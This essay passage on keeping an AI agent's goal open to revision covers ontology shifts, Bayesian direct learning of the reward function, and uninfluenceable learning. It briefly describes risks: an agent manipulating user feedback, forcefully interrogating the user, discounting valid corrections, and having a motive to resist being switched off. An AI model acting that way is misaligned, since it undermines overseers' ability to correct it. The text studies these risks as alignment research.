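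A goal also can't be completely closed to revision if the concepts it is stated in change. Someone must decide what "the third square" means in a corridor of five squares, or whether carbon-14 counts. Leaving the goal's formula unchanged still decides these questions, but by accident. An agent could forbid changes that only make its goal easier to satisfy, but it would still have to let the goal be translated into the new concepts.

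### Staying uncertain about the goal

A middle position is to treat the intended goal as an unknown fact and to revise beliefs about it only in response to evidence about the goal. Everitt and colleagues call one version of this direct learning. The agent starts with a probability for each possible reward function and a model of what the user would say or do if that function were the intended one. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities from what the user actually says or does.

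Suppose the agent in the grid world is 90% sure that the user wants rocks and 10% sure that the user wants diamonds. It expects the user to correct it in favour of diamonds with 99% probability if they want diamonds and 1% if they want rocks. After such a correction, the probability of diamonds rises to 92%. A motor failure is equally likely under both goals, so it would leave the probability at 10%, however surprising it was. The agent can therefore revise its dynamics model completely without changing its view of the goal. A closed goal corresponds to a starting probability of 1, which no evidence can change.

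The main objection is that the designer has to specify the model of the user, which describes how corrections relate to the intended reward function. The agent can't learn this relation from its own data because it never observes that function. If the designer had put the chance of a mistaken correction at 50% instead of 1%, the same correction would raise the probability of diamonds only to 18%, and the agent would go on gathering rocks. Discounting a correction is right if the user has made a mistake, but a badly specified agent would discount good corrections too.

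Learning about the goal also gives the agent a reason to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) raises the related risk that an agent will manipulate the user's feedback if its actions can affect what it learns about its goal. The paper's remedy is an *uninfluenceable* learning process, in which the learned reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control.

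To achieve this, the agent can predict what its reward function would have become under a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and waiting, and then pursue that reward function. This removes the benefit of manipulating the user, but the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest keeping an override, so that the user can switch off the learning process and the agent has no motive to resist.

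An agent that is uncertain about its goal still has to translate each candidate goal when its model changes, because each one is stated in some model's concepts. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games that don't explain their rules or goals, so the agent has to keep both open to revision. It infers object types, rules and rewards, and records candidate goals and unresolved hypotheses in ordinary language alongside a program that computes reward. If the program's representation of doors changed, a hypothesis such as "reach the red door" could stay the same, but the agent would still have to rewrite the program to match.

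When a translation is ambiguous, as when de Blanc's map splits one new square between two old ones, an AI could ask its operator instead of assigning half the utility. But the instruction to ask also depends on concepts that revision can remove. *Ontology identification* points out that an AI that defines its programmers as made of indivisible carbon atoms could be unable to find anyone to ask after it discovers quantum fields.
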